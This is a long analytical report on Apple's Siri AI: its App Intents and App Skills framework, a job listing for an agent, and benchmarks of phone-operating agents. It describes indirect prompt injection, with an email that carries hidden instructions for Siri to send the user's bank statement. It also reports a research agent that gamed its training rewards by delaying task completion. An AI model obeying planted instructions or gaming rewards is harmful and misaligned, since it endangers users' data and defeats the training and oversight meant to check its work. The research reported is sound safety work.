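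Federighi had a reason to call agents immature that day, since Apple had none to sell. It had just presented a Siri that mainly gathers information, while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to promote their agents. During the presentation he had criticized companies that "appear to be racing forward" with AI without clear regard for the people it should serve, which MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026) interprets as a dig at competitors. Agents came up only briefly, as Engadget's *I'm glad Apple isn't hyping up agentic AI (yet)* (2026) noted with approval. His remark about agents is six months old, and much of Muse's success with consumers came later, so he might put it differently now.

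Rockwell, the head of Siri's engineering, was more open about where Siri could go. *Agentic AI*, an article on the site Apfelpatient (Milan, 2026), reports that he described the engine behind Siri AI as a fundamentally modern architecture that Apple had deliberately made extensible. He also explained that an agent makes decisions and acts in a continuous loop, whereas Siri has mostly reacted to requests, so he did not present Siri AI as a full agent.

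Milan paraphrases Rockwell as saying that Apple could extend Siri in this direction relatively easily. That is plausible for the loop, because a model that can already use several tools in a row can also be told to keep going. Keeping a goal correct for a month, as in the refund example, is harder. A modern architecture makes that ability easier to add but does not make it reliable.

In June, Gurman used Rockwell's comments to predict that Apple could eventually build a competitor to OpenClaw, an agent that operates software on its user's behalf. He predicted that Apple's agent would control apps on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Because he was interpreting a public remark, his prediction adds little to the remark itself. The November newsletter is stronger evidence because Gurman wrote that he had been told about Apple's aim.

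### Ternus's first earnings call

Ternus took part in his first earnings call as chief executive on November 2, 2026. His statement in the results announcement (Apple, 2026) mentions Siri AI once, as part of the holiday lineup, after the new iPhones, home devices and a touchscreen Mac. It does not mention agents.

*苹果财报会实录* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, contains an abridged, AI-assisted translation of the earnings call. In his prepared remarks, Ternus calls Siri AI the beginning of a new chapter and the Siri that Apple had always wanted. He describes the iPhone as an intelligent personal hub that understands its owner's context, and says that more work is planned. These remarks are compatible with an agent, but they would fit almost any improvement to Siri equally well.

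The article's summary of the call is more specific, describing a gradual expansion of Siri AI in which Apple will not rush to give uncontrolled autonomous agents free rein. This is the reporter's wording, so it may be stronger or weaker than what Apple's executives said. According to the same summary, running AI models on servers is expected to raise the costs of Apple's services business, and Apple could recover some of that money by selling wider access. If that happens, people using an agent that works for weeks might well have to pay for a larger allowance.

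According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), Ternus said that Apple wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once it can be sure that users truly understand the risks. This is the most informative public statement about agents. The word "chatbots" in the title is misleading, since the remark is about agents. The article came out the day after the earnings call, so he probably said it there.

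Five days before Gurman's newsletter, Apple's chief executive had publicly said he wanted roughly what Gurman's sources described. AppleInsider paraphrases him, and "agentic tools" could mean much less than a Siri that follows a refund for a month. Still, Ternus has more authority over Apple's plans than any unnamed source, and his remark is good evidence that Apple is interested in a more autonomous Siri.

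His condition is little help in predicting when such a Siri might arrive. Apple could test whether users understand the risks, for example by asking people in a trial what the agent is allowed to do with their card, but it would also choose the test and decide what counts as passing. It could conclude in 2027 that a few clear warning screens are enough, or hold the agent back for years.

Ternus's public tone is quite different from his reported behavior inside Apple. Blake (2026) introduced a *Wired* profile of him under the headline *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI*. A week later, Bloomberg reported that he was pressing Federighi to move faster. Both can be true, because a chief executive may hurry the engineers while telling customers and investors that everything is going well. He can also want Apple to build an agent quickly and release it carefully.

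Earnings calls are a poor place to learn about future products, because companies prepare their remarks in advance and executives who promise a product by a certain date may have to answer to shareholders if it is late. MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO John Ternus criticized for delivering scripted first earnings call* (2026) describes an observer's disappointment at how little the call revealed about Ternus's thinking. So the lack of an agent announcement on the call is only weak evidence that Apple has no plan for one.

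According to The Straits Times, an Apple spokesperson did not respond to a request for comment on Bloomberg's November 19 report either. Investors still took the report seriously, with Meta's shares falling nearly 2% in late trading and Anthropic's more than 3%. The drops reflect what traders expect from Apple, and traders knew no more about its plans than other readers did.

### The November job listings

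Apple added the job listings to its website in the same week. In one, it sought a senior engineering manager for a proactive, agentic AI assistant. The Straits Times prints the longest passages from this listing, in which Apple asks candidates to imagine an agent that can "use a computer the way a capable person does". According to the listing, a team at Apple is already building the "foundation for that future", and the new manager's job is to "make it real". *Job posting seemingly confirms Apple is working on its own AI agent* (Washenko, 2026) quotes another aim, that the tools should be "capable, reliable and safe".

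The quoted passages describe the agent in much more detail than they describe the person Apple wants to hire. The agent is meant to plan jobs with several steps and carry them out with whatever tools they need, including apps, web browsers, typed commands and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. It is also meant to "coordinate specialized subagents along the way". AiSeek's claim about sub-agents was therefore correct, although it had looked doubtful coming from an aggregator.

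The table compares the abilities that the press has reported for the planned agent with Apple's own words.

| Reported ability | Closest wording in the listing | Closest remark by an executive |
|---|---|---|
| Operating apps | It "works across apps"; "general-purpose computer-use agents" | Ternus: Apple wants agentic tools in Siri AI |
| Using websites and other companies' services | It browses the web, "calls services" and may "use credentials" | None |
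| Keeping track of a goal | None; "proactive" is the nearest term | None |
| Working out the next step | It plans, and "chooses the right tool for each step" | Rockwell: an agent makes decisions in a loop |
| Long tasks without supervision | "Multistep tasks", with no length given | Federighi: "very early days" |

The listing matches the reports most closely where it describes operating software. Computer use, the technique that lets ChatGPT and Muse control a Mac, is a form of screen operation. An agent that picks a tool for each step could send a request through a shop's API if there is one and use the shop's website if not. The word "browsing" left open whether the agent could log in to accounts, and the phrase about credentials suggests that it could. The quoted text does not mention payments.

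Keeping track of a goal over time is the central ability in Gurman's newsletter, but it is the one that Apple's own words support least. None of the passages in The Straits Times mentions memory or a task that stays open between conversations. A proactive assistant needs some idea of what its user wants, but it could suggest leaving early because of traffic and then forget about it. "Multistep" could describe a job that takes two minutes.

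The listing's wording also fits a Mac better than an iPhone. It describes people moving between a browser, a document, a terminal (a window for typing commands) and an editor. An iPhone does not come with a terminal, which makes it more plausible that the listing is for a separate Mac tool. It could still be for Siri, because the agent could run its commands on a server and send only the result to the phone. It could, for example, write a short program to add up forty receipts without the user seeing any code. The most likely explanation is that Apple is building general technology for agents, and Siri on the iPhone might get only part of it.

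### Safety and privacy in the listing

Apple's public statements are most consistent about safety. Ternus wants users to understand the risks first, and Apple asks for "strong permission models, sandboxing and transparency" in the listing. A permission model is a set of rules for what the agent may do alone and what needs the user's approval. In the refund example, it might let Siri read the courier's tracking page at any time but require approval before Siri writes to the shop. Transparency would mean the user can see afterwards which pages Siri read and what it sent.

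The Straits Times explains sandboxing as a way for engineers to test software safely, but the term also covers limits on finished software, which matter more here. Apple already runs each iPhone app in a sandbox that keeps it away from other apps' data. An agent that works across apps needs some exceptions to those limits, and attackers could try to exploit each exception through a malicious email or website. This may be part of why the listing treats safety as something to design in from the start.

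Apple also promises in the listing that the agent will work "privately", which is harder for an agent than for Siri AI. On the earnings call, Ternus said that nobody, including Apple, can access Siri AI users' data. But a shop would see any message the agent sent it, so the promise can only cover what Apple and its suppliers see. Standing tasks are also difficult because Apple designed Private Cloud Compute not to keep a user's data, yet Siri would have to keep track of the refund for a month. It could store the goal on the iPhone, or encrypted in iCloud, and send the servers only what they need for each check.

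### What a listing can prove

A job listing is good evidence of what a company is doing now. Apple wrote this one and would gain little by inviting engineers to interviews for work that does not exist. The articles by Pandey and Levytam describe the same hiring effort, so they add no separate evidence.

The listing is also an advertisement aimed at skilled engineers whom OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would like to hire too. "Imagine an AI agent" is meant to appeal to ambitious people, and a cautious list of what the first version will and won't do would attract fewer of them. The abilities in the listing are therefore better read as what Apple hopes to build eventually than as a feature list for iOS 28.

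The quoted passages give no date, but the vacancy is some evidence of how far along the work is. If the new manager started in February 2027, about four months would remain before Apple's usual June preview and seven before the September release. The existing team may have most of the foundation ready by then, so a first version in 2027 is possible, but it would have to be mostly the work of people who were already at Apple when the job was listed.

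## What Siri can already do in released and test software

Siri AI already has a way to act in apps. Apple has documented it in some detail, and developers can test it by connecting an app to Siri.

### How Siri AI acts in an app

The system depends on App Intents, the framework apps use to declare their actions and data. Other Apple software can use the same declarations, so an action can also appear in the Shortcuts app. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), a session from its June developers conference, demonstrates the process with a sample messaging app called UnicornChat.

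The developer first describes the app's content as entities, such as the events in a calendar app or the contacts, conversations and messages in UnicornChat. The description covers each entity's type, how to identify it and which properties matter, such as a date or a title. The developer then describes the app's actions, which Apple calls intents, and the values, or parameters, that each one requires. For example, sending a message requires a recipient and a text.

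Schemas are Apple's templates for common entities and actions. If an app adopts the template for sending a message, its developer doesn't have to teach Siri the many ways people might ask to send one. Apple added these templates to the framework in June 2024 so developers could start preparing their apps more than two years before Siri AI reached the public.

Suppose the user tells Siri to ask Glow, one of the unicorns, for a movie recommendation. The model interprets the sentence and chooses the action for sending a message. It finds the recipient, Glow, among the app's contacts and takes the text from what the user said. Personal context can supply details the user leaves out, such as who "my wife" is, and the screen's contents can identify "this message". If a required value is still missing, Siri asks for it. The app's own code then sends the message, without the app having to open, and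 returns the sent message as a new entity, which Siri can report or use in another step.

Siri can search an app's content by meaning as well as by name if the app has added that content to the Spotlight index. For example, a request for messages about movies can find one that mentions only a film's title. When data is too large for the index or changes too often, Siri passes the user's words to the app, which runs its own search without Siri's ability to search by meaning. A courier's tracking information would probably be handled this way.

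Some actions need the user's approval first. When the developer in the demonstration adds the action for sending messages but not the one for drafting them, the app won't build in Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Siri needs the draft when the user has to confirm the message. Charles Wiltgen's *app intents ref*, an independent guide to the framework, lists further controls. Developers can let an action run at any time or require the user to authenticate first, and they can ask for confirmation before a destructive action. Each developer therefore decides much of how cautious Siri is in their app, and two shops could set different rules for the same kind of order.

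Siri's awareness of what is on the screen is different from the ability to operate it. In the method Apple teaches developers, an app labels the items on its display with the matching entities, so Siri can tell which message "this" refers to. Siri still acts by calling an action the app has declared. If a shop's app has a "Return item" button but no declared action for returns, this method gives Siri no way to press the button.

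In July, before the release, Lovejoy (2026) reported in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that some testers could ask Siri AI for their electric car's remaining charge, but a colleague who tried it with his own car had no success. After the release, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) described a trial in which David Pogue gave Siri AI 125 requests. The article's headline suggests that most of them worked. Giving an assistant many separate requests is a fair test of it, but provides little evidence of whether Siri could keep working on a single task.

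### What the iOS 27.3 preview adds

On November 3, 2026, Apple removed the main limit on Siri AI in a developer preview released with the first betas of iOS 27.3. Until then, Siri AI could act in another company's app only if the task fitted one of Apple's templates, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers, but apps can't ship it*. Apple's documentation sorts the templates into 13 main groups, such as mail, calendar and maps. The limit had confused developers. In June, zulfishah asked on Apple's forum whether ordinary App Intents would work with the new Siri at all, in a post titled *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*.

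In the preview, any app can offer Siri actions of its own design, such as checking a delivery or placing an order, without special permission from Apple. Siri can also find anything an app has put into the Spotlight index, whether or not it fits a template. Users often don't have to name the app. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes an example from Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac in which the user can ask Siri to change the address while a ride-sharing app is displaying the progress of a ride.

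App Skills, the other large addition, help Siri combine actions. A skill is a set of written instructions that comes with an app. According to Apple's documentation, as quoted by Viticci (2026) in *Siri AI’s Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, a skill can specify which action to use for each step, the order of the steps, how to tell similar items apart, and what Siri should not do. Siri's model can adapt these instructions to the request, whereas a Shortcuts automation has fixed steps. This makes skills more flexible but harder to test, because developers can't be certain that the model will follow every instruction every time.

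Apple uses an open format for these files. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer whom Tsai quotes, notes that agents such as Claude and Codex could read them too. A shop that writes a skill for Siri has therefore also done part of the work needed to support rival agents.

Viticci found three of Apple's own skills in the first beta, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes. Apple's instructions for managing files explain Siri's tools by comparing them with bash commands, which people type to control a computer. AI models have usually seen many bash commands in training, so the comparison may just be a quick way to explain an unfamiliar tool. It is not evidence that Siri can run such commands, which the agent in Apple's November job listing is meant to do.

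The part of Siri AI that reads the skills is called "agentic planner" in iOS 27's code. The name is reasonable because, within one request, Siri chooses a skill, reads it, calls actions and uses the results. It does not imply that Siri can keep working after the request ends.

### One request through two apps

In Apple's example, the user asks Siri to send their favorite sneakers to their partner in a particular messaging app. The table shows the likely sequence, reconstructed from Apple's documentation and the tools Viticci found in the beta. `FindFavorites` is an invented name, because each shop would name its own action. The other names in code type are Apple's.

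| Step | What Siri calls or reads | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `available_skills` | The names and short descriptions of the skills it can choose from |
| 2 | `view_skill`, for the shop's skill about saved products | The full instructions, for example to use the favorites list and not past orders |
| 3 | `FindFavorites`, with "sneakers" as the product type | A product entity with a name, a picture and a link |
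| 4 | Contacts, to find the user's partner | A person, whom the messaging app matches with one of its own contacts |
| 5 | `draftMessage`, with the partner and the product | A draft for the user to approve, if approval is required |
| 6 | `sendMessage`, with the same values | The sent message, as a new entity |

Between steps 3 and 5, the product has to move from one app to the other. To allow this, the shop's developer declares how to export a product in a format other apps can read, without having to specify which app will receive it. Apple had already described such transfers in June, using the example of texting someone a plane ticket. With the November preview, the sending app no longer has to fit one of Apple's templates.

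The sequence can stop at several points. If the user has saved two pairs of sneakers, Siri has to ask which pair is the favorite. Another tool, `get_skill_response`, can pass on such follow-up questions. If the partner doesn't use the messaging app, step 4 finds no match. The user can easily solve these problems while holding the phone, but an agent could run into them when nobody is there to answer.

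### Who gets each part, and when

| Part | Developers can test it from | The public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI, with actions that fit Apple's templates | June 8, 2026 | From September 14, 2026, as a beta |
| Wider control of 15 Apple apps | November 3, 2026 | Probably in December 2026, with iOS 27.3 |
| Custom actions and App Skills in other companies' apps | November 3, 2026 | Spring 2027 at the earliest |
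| Another assistant in place of Siri AI | Not open to developers | No date |

iOS 27.3 was still in testing on December 4. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) reported that developers had received the third beta on November 30 and public testers a day later. It expected the finished update in mid-December, and The News International's *Apple iOS 27.3 update* (2026) expected it in the first half of the month. The timing of the third beta makes both forecasts plausible.

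Apple's November 3 announcement supports a December date for the new Siri abilities in its own apps, rather than the spring date in the headline of AppleInsider's November 8 report. Apple wrote that it had already started bringing these abilities to its own apps, from Calendar to Weather. It gave spring only as the time when App Store submissions from outside developers would open. Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026) confirms that the betas brought major Siri AI features to Safari.

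The headline could still be partly right. Apple wrote only that it had "started" the rollout, and three skills for 15 apps is not many. If Apple adds more actions in a later update, some control of its apps will arrive in spring. Apple could also remove an unfinished feature before iOS 27.3 comes out.

*Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that other companies can now test Siri integrations for their apps internally, and that App Store submissions open in spring. The integrations will reach users somewhat later, since Apple has to review the apps and users have to install the new versions. Apple had not published the terms when it announced the preview, so developers have to plan without knowing the rules. Apple also warned them that the framework and Siri's behavior may change.

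Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that the Siri AI restriction on iPhones and iPads in the European Union still applies and also covers the Apple Watch, and that children under 13 cannot use Siri AI. A German shop could write its actions now, but its customers in Germany could not yet use them on an iPhone.

### Where the processing happens

Siri AI uses models both on the device and on Private Cloud Compute, but Apple keeps the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox, which gives Siri access to app actions, entirely on the device. In the sneakers example, the phone would therefore search for the contact, while a server model might work out the order of the steps. The messaging app would still send the message over the internet.

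In the Private Cloud Compute design Apple published in 2024, the device encrypts a request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. Outside researchers can inspect that software, so users don't have to rely entirely on Apple's word about privacy.

Each check in a month-long job could count toward the daily limits on server features. According to Radar Digital, these limits vary with the complexity of the request and how busy the servers are, and Apple plans to sell expanded access at a price it has not announced. Checking for a refund once a day would use little of the daily limit, but comparing flights every ten minutes could use a lot.

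Apple could avoid part of this by doing more of the work on the device. But in June, its most powerful on-device model required an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or a similarly well-equipped iPad or Mac. Apple named expressive voices and better dictation as the model's features, and these have little to do with planning.

### Code for replacing Siri AI

In September 2026, developers found code in iOS 27 that would let users replace Siri AI with Claude or ChatGPT. Apple has not announced the feature. The code is probably the same as the private interfaces Nicolas described for an outside server model. Apple's own software can use private interfaces, but ordinary App Store apps cannot.

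Claude's access to apps would depend on how much of Siri the user could replace. If Claude took over only the server model's role, it could presumably call the same app actions as Siri AI, and Apple could keep control of confirmations. In the sneakers example, Claude would work out the steps and the iPhone would carry them out. If Claude replaced the whole assistant, it would need its own access to the shop and the messaging app. Nicolas's description fits the first arrangement better. Either way, any part of a request sent to Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers would probably lose Private Cloud Compute's protection.

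This could give iPhone users a more capable agent before Apple finishes its own. But most of what Siri AI lacks for long jobs has to come from the system around the model, so a better model alone would not be enough.

### What is missing for an agent

In the 27.3 beta, Siri AI could probably do the first day's work on the refund from the earlier example. It could find the order in Mail and, if the shop had connected its app, look up the status of the return. The request would end once Siri had answered.

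To continue a task, Siri would need a stored goal, and Apple has documented only features that resemble one. The Siri app keeps past conversations, and Shaw (2026) reports in *Apple rolls out iOS 27.2 with Siri AI memory and five languages* that the October update gave Siri AI a memory. That memory might record that the user prefers refunds to store credit, but this preference would not give Siri a task to complete. Viticci writes that the beta's planner holds a skill's instructions for "the current turn", which suggests that Apple built it around single exchanges. Adding a small record that persists between exchanges should be easier than keeping that record correct for a month.

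Something must also trigger Siri on day 17, and Apple is fairly close to providing that. Besides Safari's Notify Me, Apple offers automations in the Shortcuts app that can start at a set time or when an email arrives, and can include a step in which an AI model reads text. A patient user could already build an automation that checks each new email from the shop and reports whether it mentions a payment. But if the shop wrote that it couldn't find the parcel, the automation could only report this, and the user would have to take over.

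Apple lets single actions run in the background. Matthew Cassinelli's *WWDC26 Sessions* lists `LongRunningIntent`, which Apple introduced for work that takes more than 30 seconds. It would suit an app that has to export a long video. In *App Intents*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer asks about an action that starts at once but returns its result minutes later. The refund needs something different, since Siri would do almost nothing for two weeks and then work for a few seconds. Apple could allow that without draining the battery. The lock screen is a harder problem, because an action that requires the user to authenticate cannot run while the user is asleep.

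Apple has documented some ways to handle failed steps, but no general method for recovering from them. Siri can ask for a missing value, an app can report an error, and developers have been able to make some actions undoable since iOS 26. Undoing works for an archived file, but not for a message that someone has read. Retrying can also be risky. If Siri orders a pair of shoes and the connection fails after the shop accepts the order but before the confirmation arrives, the order would appear to have failed, and repeating it would leave the user with two pairs. A careful agent would check the order history before retrying, which is possible only if the shop has made that history available to Siri.

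The user would also need a record of what Siri did. The conversation history in the Siri app provides part of this, and each action can return an entity that identifies its result. Since 2024, users have also been able to export a report of the requests their device sent to Private Cloud Compute, but it covers only the server's part of the work. A useful record for the refund would show that Siri read the courier's page on day 3, wrote to the shop on day 17 and sent a photo on day 20, and would include the exact text and photo. Apple has not documented a record this complete for Siri's actions in apps.

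Lasting consent is probably the hardest to design. Apple's existing confirmations cover one action at a time, and its longer-lasting controls mostly restrict what Siri can access. AiSeek's *iOS 27.3 Developer Preview Opens Siri AI Integration to Third-Party Apps* (2026) reports that users have been able to exclude apps from Siri AI since iOS 27.2, and that developers choose what Siri can read and do in their apps. An agent would need permission to take particular actions within set limits. For example, a user might allow Siri to write to one shop about one order, at most three times and without sending photos, until the refund arrives. No control in Apple's preview is that specific.

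Such permissions would be attractive to attackers. According to The Executive Brief's *Apple turns Siri into an enterprise app action layer*, Apple devoted a developer session in June to the risks of agentic features, including indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI model in content it reads. For example, an email that appears to come from the shop could contain instructions for Siri to send the user's bank statement as proof of purchase. The user has a chance to notice this in the draft when making a single request, but if Siri already has lasting permission to reply, the limit on what it may attach would have to stop the statement from going out.

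## Controlled tests of agents that operate phones

Researchers, some of them at Apple, have tested how well AI agents do everyday tasks on a phone. They normally give every model the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with rules for judging success. None of these tests involved Siri AI or the planned agent.

### Several apps on one iPhone

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on a simulated iPhone. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, built 26 apps modeled on ones such as Uber and WhatsApp and filled them with a fictional person's data. The data is consistent across apps, so a food order also appears as a charge in the bank app and a receipt in Mail. Of the 133 tasks, 27 need one app, 60 need two to eight, and 46 require the agent to find a pattern in the person's data, such as the most common commute. An agent could take up to 50 steps per task.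 GPT-5.4 Mini, one of the six models, also judged the results. In a sample, its verdicts matched those of human judges 89% of the time.

Every model did the tasks twice. In one round it saw only screenshots. In the other it also received a list of the buttons and labels on the screen, usually along with extra commands such as opening an app directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result:

| Tasks | Screenshots only | With the list and extra commands |
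|---|---|---|
| One app (27) | 70% | 82% |
| Several apps (60) | 20% | 37% |
| Patterns in personal data (46) | 9% | 54% |
| All (133) | 26% | 52% |

Jang and colleagues regard the list as privileged access, because another company's agent could not get it on a customer's iPhone. Apple could give it to its own agent, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to what Siri could do with such a model. Opening apps directly helped a lot. Opus failed 26 tasks with screenshots alone that it passed with the extra access, and about 70% of those failures included trouble with the home screen or switching apps.

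The list did not help the smaller models, which matters if Apple wants to run the agent on the phone. GPT-5.4 Mini's success rate fell from 26% to 16%, probably because the list added more text at each step than the model could handle. Qwen3.5, an open model, improved from 13% to 25% when it could call structured tools for each app. These tools resemble the actions that apps declare through App Intents.

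The five commercial models failed 422 times in the round with the list. They used all 50 steps in 51% of these failures, gave up early in 26%, and stopped after doing most of the work in 23%. A higher step limit might have helped with the first group, since Opus's success rate on the personal-data tasks rose from 17% after 30 steps to 54% after 50. It would not help an agent that treats an unfinished task as complete. Opus met 81% of the individual requirements on average, but someone who asks Siri to order dinner and tell the guests needs it to do both.

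*PhoneBuddy* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents trained specifically for phones. It attributes this partly to training tasks that mostly stay within one app, but adds that working across apps also strains an agent's memory and coordination, so more varied training may not be enough.

### Requests that leave something out

People rarely give an assistant every detail it needs. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such incomplete requests, using the same simulated apps and fictional user. Most of the researchers work at Apple, and they published the paper on October 27, less than two weeks before Gurman's newsletter.

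Each agent received a log of 3,051 things Jordan had done and could ask a simulated user questions. One request was to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent could find the restaurant in the log, but only the user knew the time and the number of guests. There were 130 tasks with missing details, and in some of them the log could supply everything that was missing.

Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. The other models got everything right in 26% to 39% of them. Operating the apps was thus no longer the main obstacle for the best model. The agents asked the user for information too rarely, between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task, although a task contained on average 0.89 details that only the user could supply. One agent had to book a round trip without being told the dates. It never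 treated the dates as something to decide and kept those the app had already filled in.

Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54% when it had to look for missing details and ask about them before starting. It also became more annoying, because more than half of what it asked for was unnecessary.

Questions at the start can't cover everything in a standing task. In the refund example, the agent can't ask on day 0 whether the user prefers $120 in store credit or $108 on the card, because the shop doesn't make that offer until day 24. The agents did ask 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option turned out to be unavailable. An unexpected offer from a shop is a similar situation, so it might also prompt a question, but the dangerous cases are those in which nothing visibly goes wrong.

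More personal context does not solve this problem. With more of Jordan's history, the agents guessed preferences better and asked fewer unnecessary questions. But Qwen3.8-27B asked for 21% of the necessary details when it had the full log, down from 34% with no history. Access to mail and messages could similarly lead Siri to guess when it should ask.

### Apple's own agent for iPhone apps

Apple has studied screen understanding for years, for example with Ferret-UI, a model that interprets a phone's display. In October 2026 its researchers trained an agent to operate real iPhone apps. Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* that the largest models are too expensive for everyday use, often costing several dollars per task. They therefore trained a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable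 numbers).

The agent has two parts. A planning model uses the screenshot and its notes on earlier steps to write the next step and a plan for the rest. A second model turns that step into an action at an exact point on the screen. If the request is too vague, the planning model can prompt the user for details.

The planning model learned by trial and error on up to 512 virtual iPhones at once. Another AI model gave it one point for each useful step and two for finishing the task. An early version learned to delay finishing, which earned it more points for steps that looked useful. The researchers fixed this by making each step worth half as much as the one before. The points for steps then add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2, so the agent no longer gained by dragging out a task.

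UINavBench has 116 tasks in 36 real iOS apps. Apple's agent completed 16.7% of them before the trial-and-error training. Afterwards, its best version completed 32.4%, the same as Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro when that model did the planning. This is impressive for a small model, but a product that failed about two out of three tasks would be too unreliable to use. On iOSWorld, which uses invented apps, no version of Apple's agent scored above 9.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.5%. The agent sometimes searched for the invented apps in the App Store and tried to install real ones with similar names.

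The November job listing fits a Mac better than an iPhone, but the paper shows that Apple has also worked on software that operates an iPhone's screen. The paper does not show that Apple will use this agent in a product.

Older results from Android phones are a poor guide to the iPhone. AndroidWorld, a widely used benchmark from 2024, has 116 tasks in 20 apps. Duan and colleagues measured AndroidWorld scores of 60.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32.8% for the best version of their own agent, though another team's set-up could give different scores. Duan and colleagues suspect that the large models do better on Android partly because it has far more public training data.

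An agent that does well in one app may do worse in another, even on the same operating system. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) gives average success rates for several agents doing the same kinds of notes tasks in six Android apps. The average was 52% in the app AndroidWorld uses, but only 18% to 36% in the other five. The drop was smaller for to-do apps, from 49% to between 31% and 43%. An agent that handles returns well in a big retailer's app might therefore struggle with a small shop's.

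### Why length matters

If the chance of success at each step rises from 95%, as in the earlier illustration, to 98%, the chance of completing a 20-step task rises from about 36% to about 67% (0.98²⁰). This again assumes that errors are independent and that the agent doesn't recover from them. At 98% per step, the chance of completing a 50-step task is about 36%.

Checking changes this considerably. Suppose the agent looks at the result of every step, notices a share *d* of its mistakes, and tries each of those steps once more with the same 98% chance. A step then succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × *d* × 0.98, which gives these results for the whole task:

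| Steps | No checking | Notices half its mistakes | Notices 80% | Notices all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 92% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 60% | 81% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 36% | 65% | 96% |

An agent that notices most of its mistakes can therefore do fairly long tasks without being any better at the individual steps. But real agents' mistakes are often not independent, and an agent that misunderstands a screen may misunderstand it again when it retries. In one iOSWorld run, Qwen3.5 made the same swipe 38 times in a row. Retrying after a faulty check can also do harm, as in the example of the shoes ordered twice.

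Some direct evidence suggests that checking helps, though it comes from desktop computers. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that divides a long job into smaller ones and has a separate, read-only checker inspect the computer after each of them. With this system, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 8.3% of the long tasks in the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, up from 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3% on a selection of 34 tasks, which still leaves about two thirds unfinished. Some of the gain may come from dividing up the work rather than the checking.

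*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) also points out that a final score shows whether an agent completed a task but not how reliably it worked. An agent that opened three wrong screens and then succeeded by luck gets the same score as one that went straight to the right button, even though the first is more likely to fail next time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. An agent that checks for a refund every day has to be right consistently. When the models had to be consistent across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

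Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped the models much less with images than with text. This is a problem for screen operation, which depends on reading a display correctly many times. It matters less for declared actions, because Siri then receives an order's status as data. The exam probably understates how well the models do on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It also consists of single questions rather than tasks in which an agent can notice and correct a mistake.

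### Jobs that stay open for weeks

Phone benchmarks provide almost no evidence about standing tasks. In iOSWorld and iPrefBench, an agent starts from a fresh copy of the phone, works for at most 50 steps and stops. It never has to wait for days and then remember why, as it would to follow up on the refund on day 17. Even the long tasks in these tests are long because they have many steps, while the refund takes only a few.

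Proactive agents act or make suggestions before the user asks. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of them for stopping at predictions or suggestions, without checking whether the agent could then do the job on a phone. For example, it is much easier for an agent to suggest complaining about a late refund than to file the complaint correctly.

None of these tests shows whether an agent can keep its record of the goal correct while the shop, the courier and the user all make changes. Current models may still be able to handle a month-long job.

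### Which actions need approval

Apple began studying the consequences of an agent's actions well before Siri AI. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) had 15 people record actions in phone apps, such as sending a message or changing an account setting. Trained raters then sorted the actions into three levels. They put 27% in the lowest level, which an agent could safely do alone, and 49% in the middle level, which users would want to confirm or see summarized first. They put the remaining 24%, such as permanently deleting an account, in the highest level, which people would want to do themselves. The researchers had asked for examples that might make people uncomfortable, so ordinary phone use would include fewer serious actions.

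The AI models of the time were bad at assessing this. The best one matched the human rating in 58% of cases, while always choosing the middle level would have matched it in 49%. The models often overestimated the danger. One put clearing an already empty calculator history in the highest level, and an agent that rated actions this way would constantly interrupt its user. Current models are probably much better, but the results from iPrefBench suggest that they are still weak at deciding when to ask.

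A rule such as "ask before anything that can't be undone" would be harder to apply than it sounds. The first two raters agreed on an action's overall level 95% of the time, but they agreed on how reversible it was only 56% of the time. An order, for example, can be canceled with one tap before the shop ships it, but afterwards the buyer has to return the item.

Apple has also asked people how they want agents to behave. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) had 20 people book a holiday home or shop online through a simulated agent operated by a researcher. Some of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous or risky. The paper lists 21 things a designer should consider, including whether the user can pause the agent, take over from it, go back a step, and refuse permission for an action with serious consequences. It does not rank these or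 identify which design works best.

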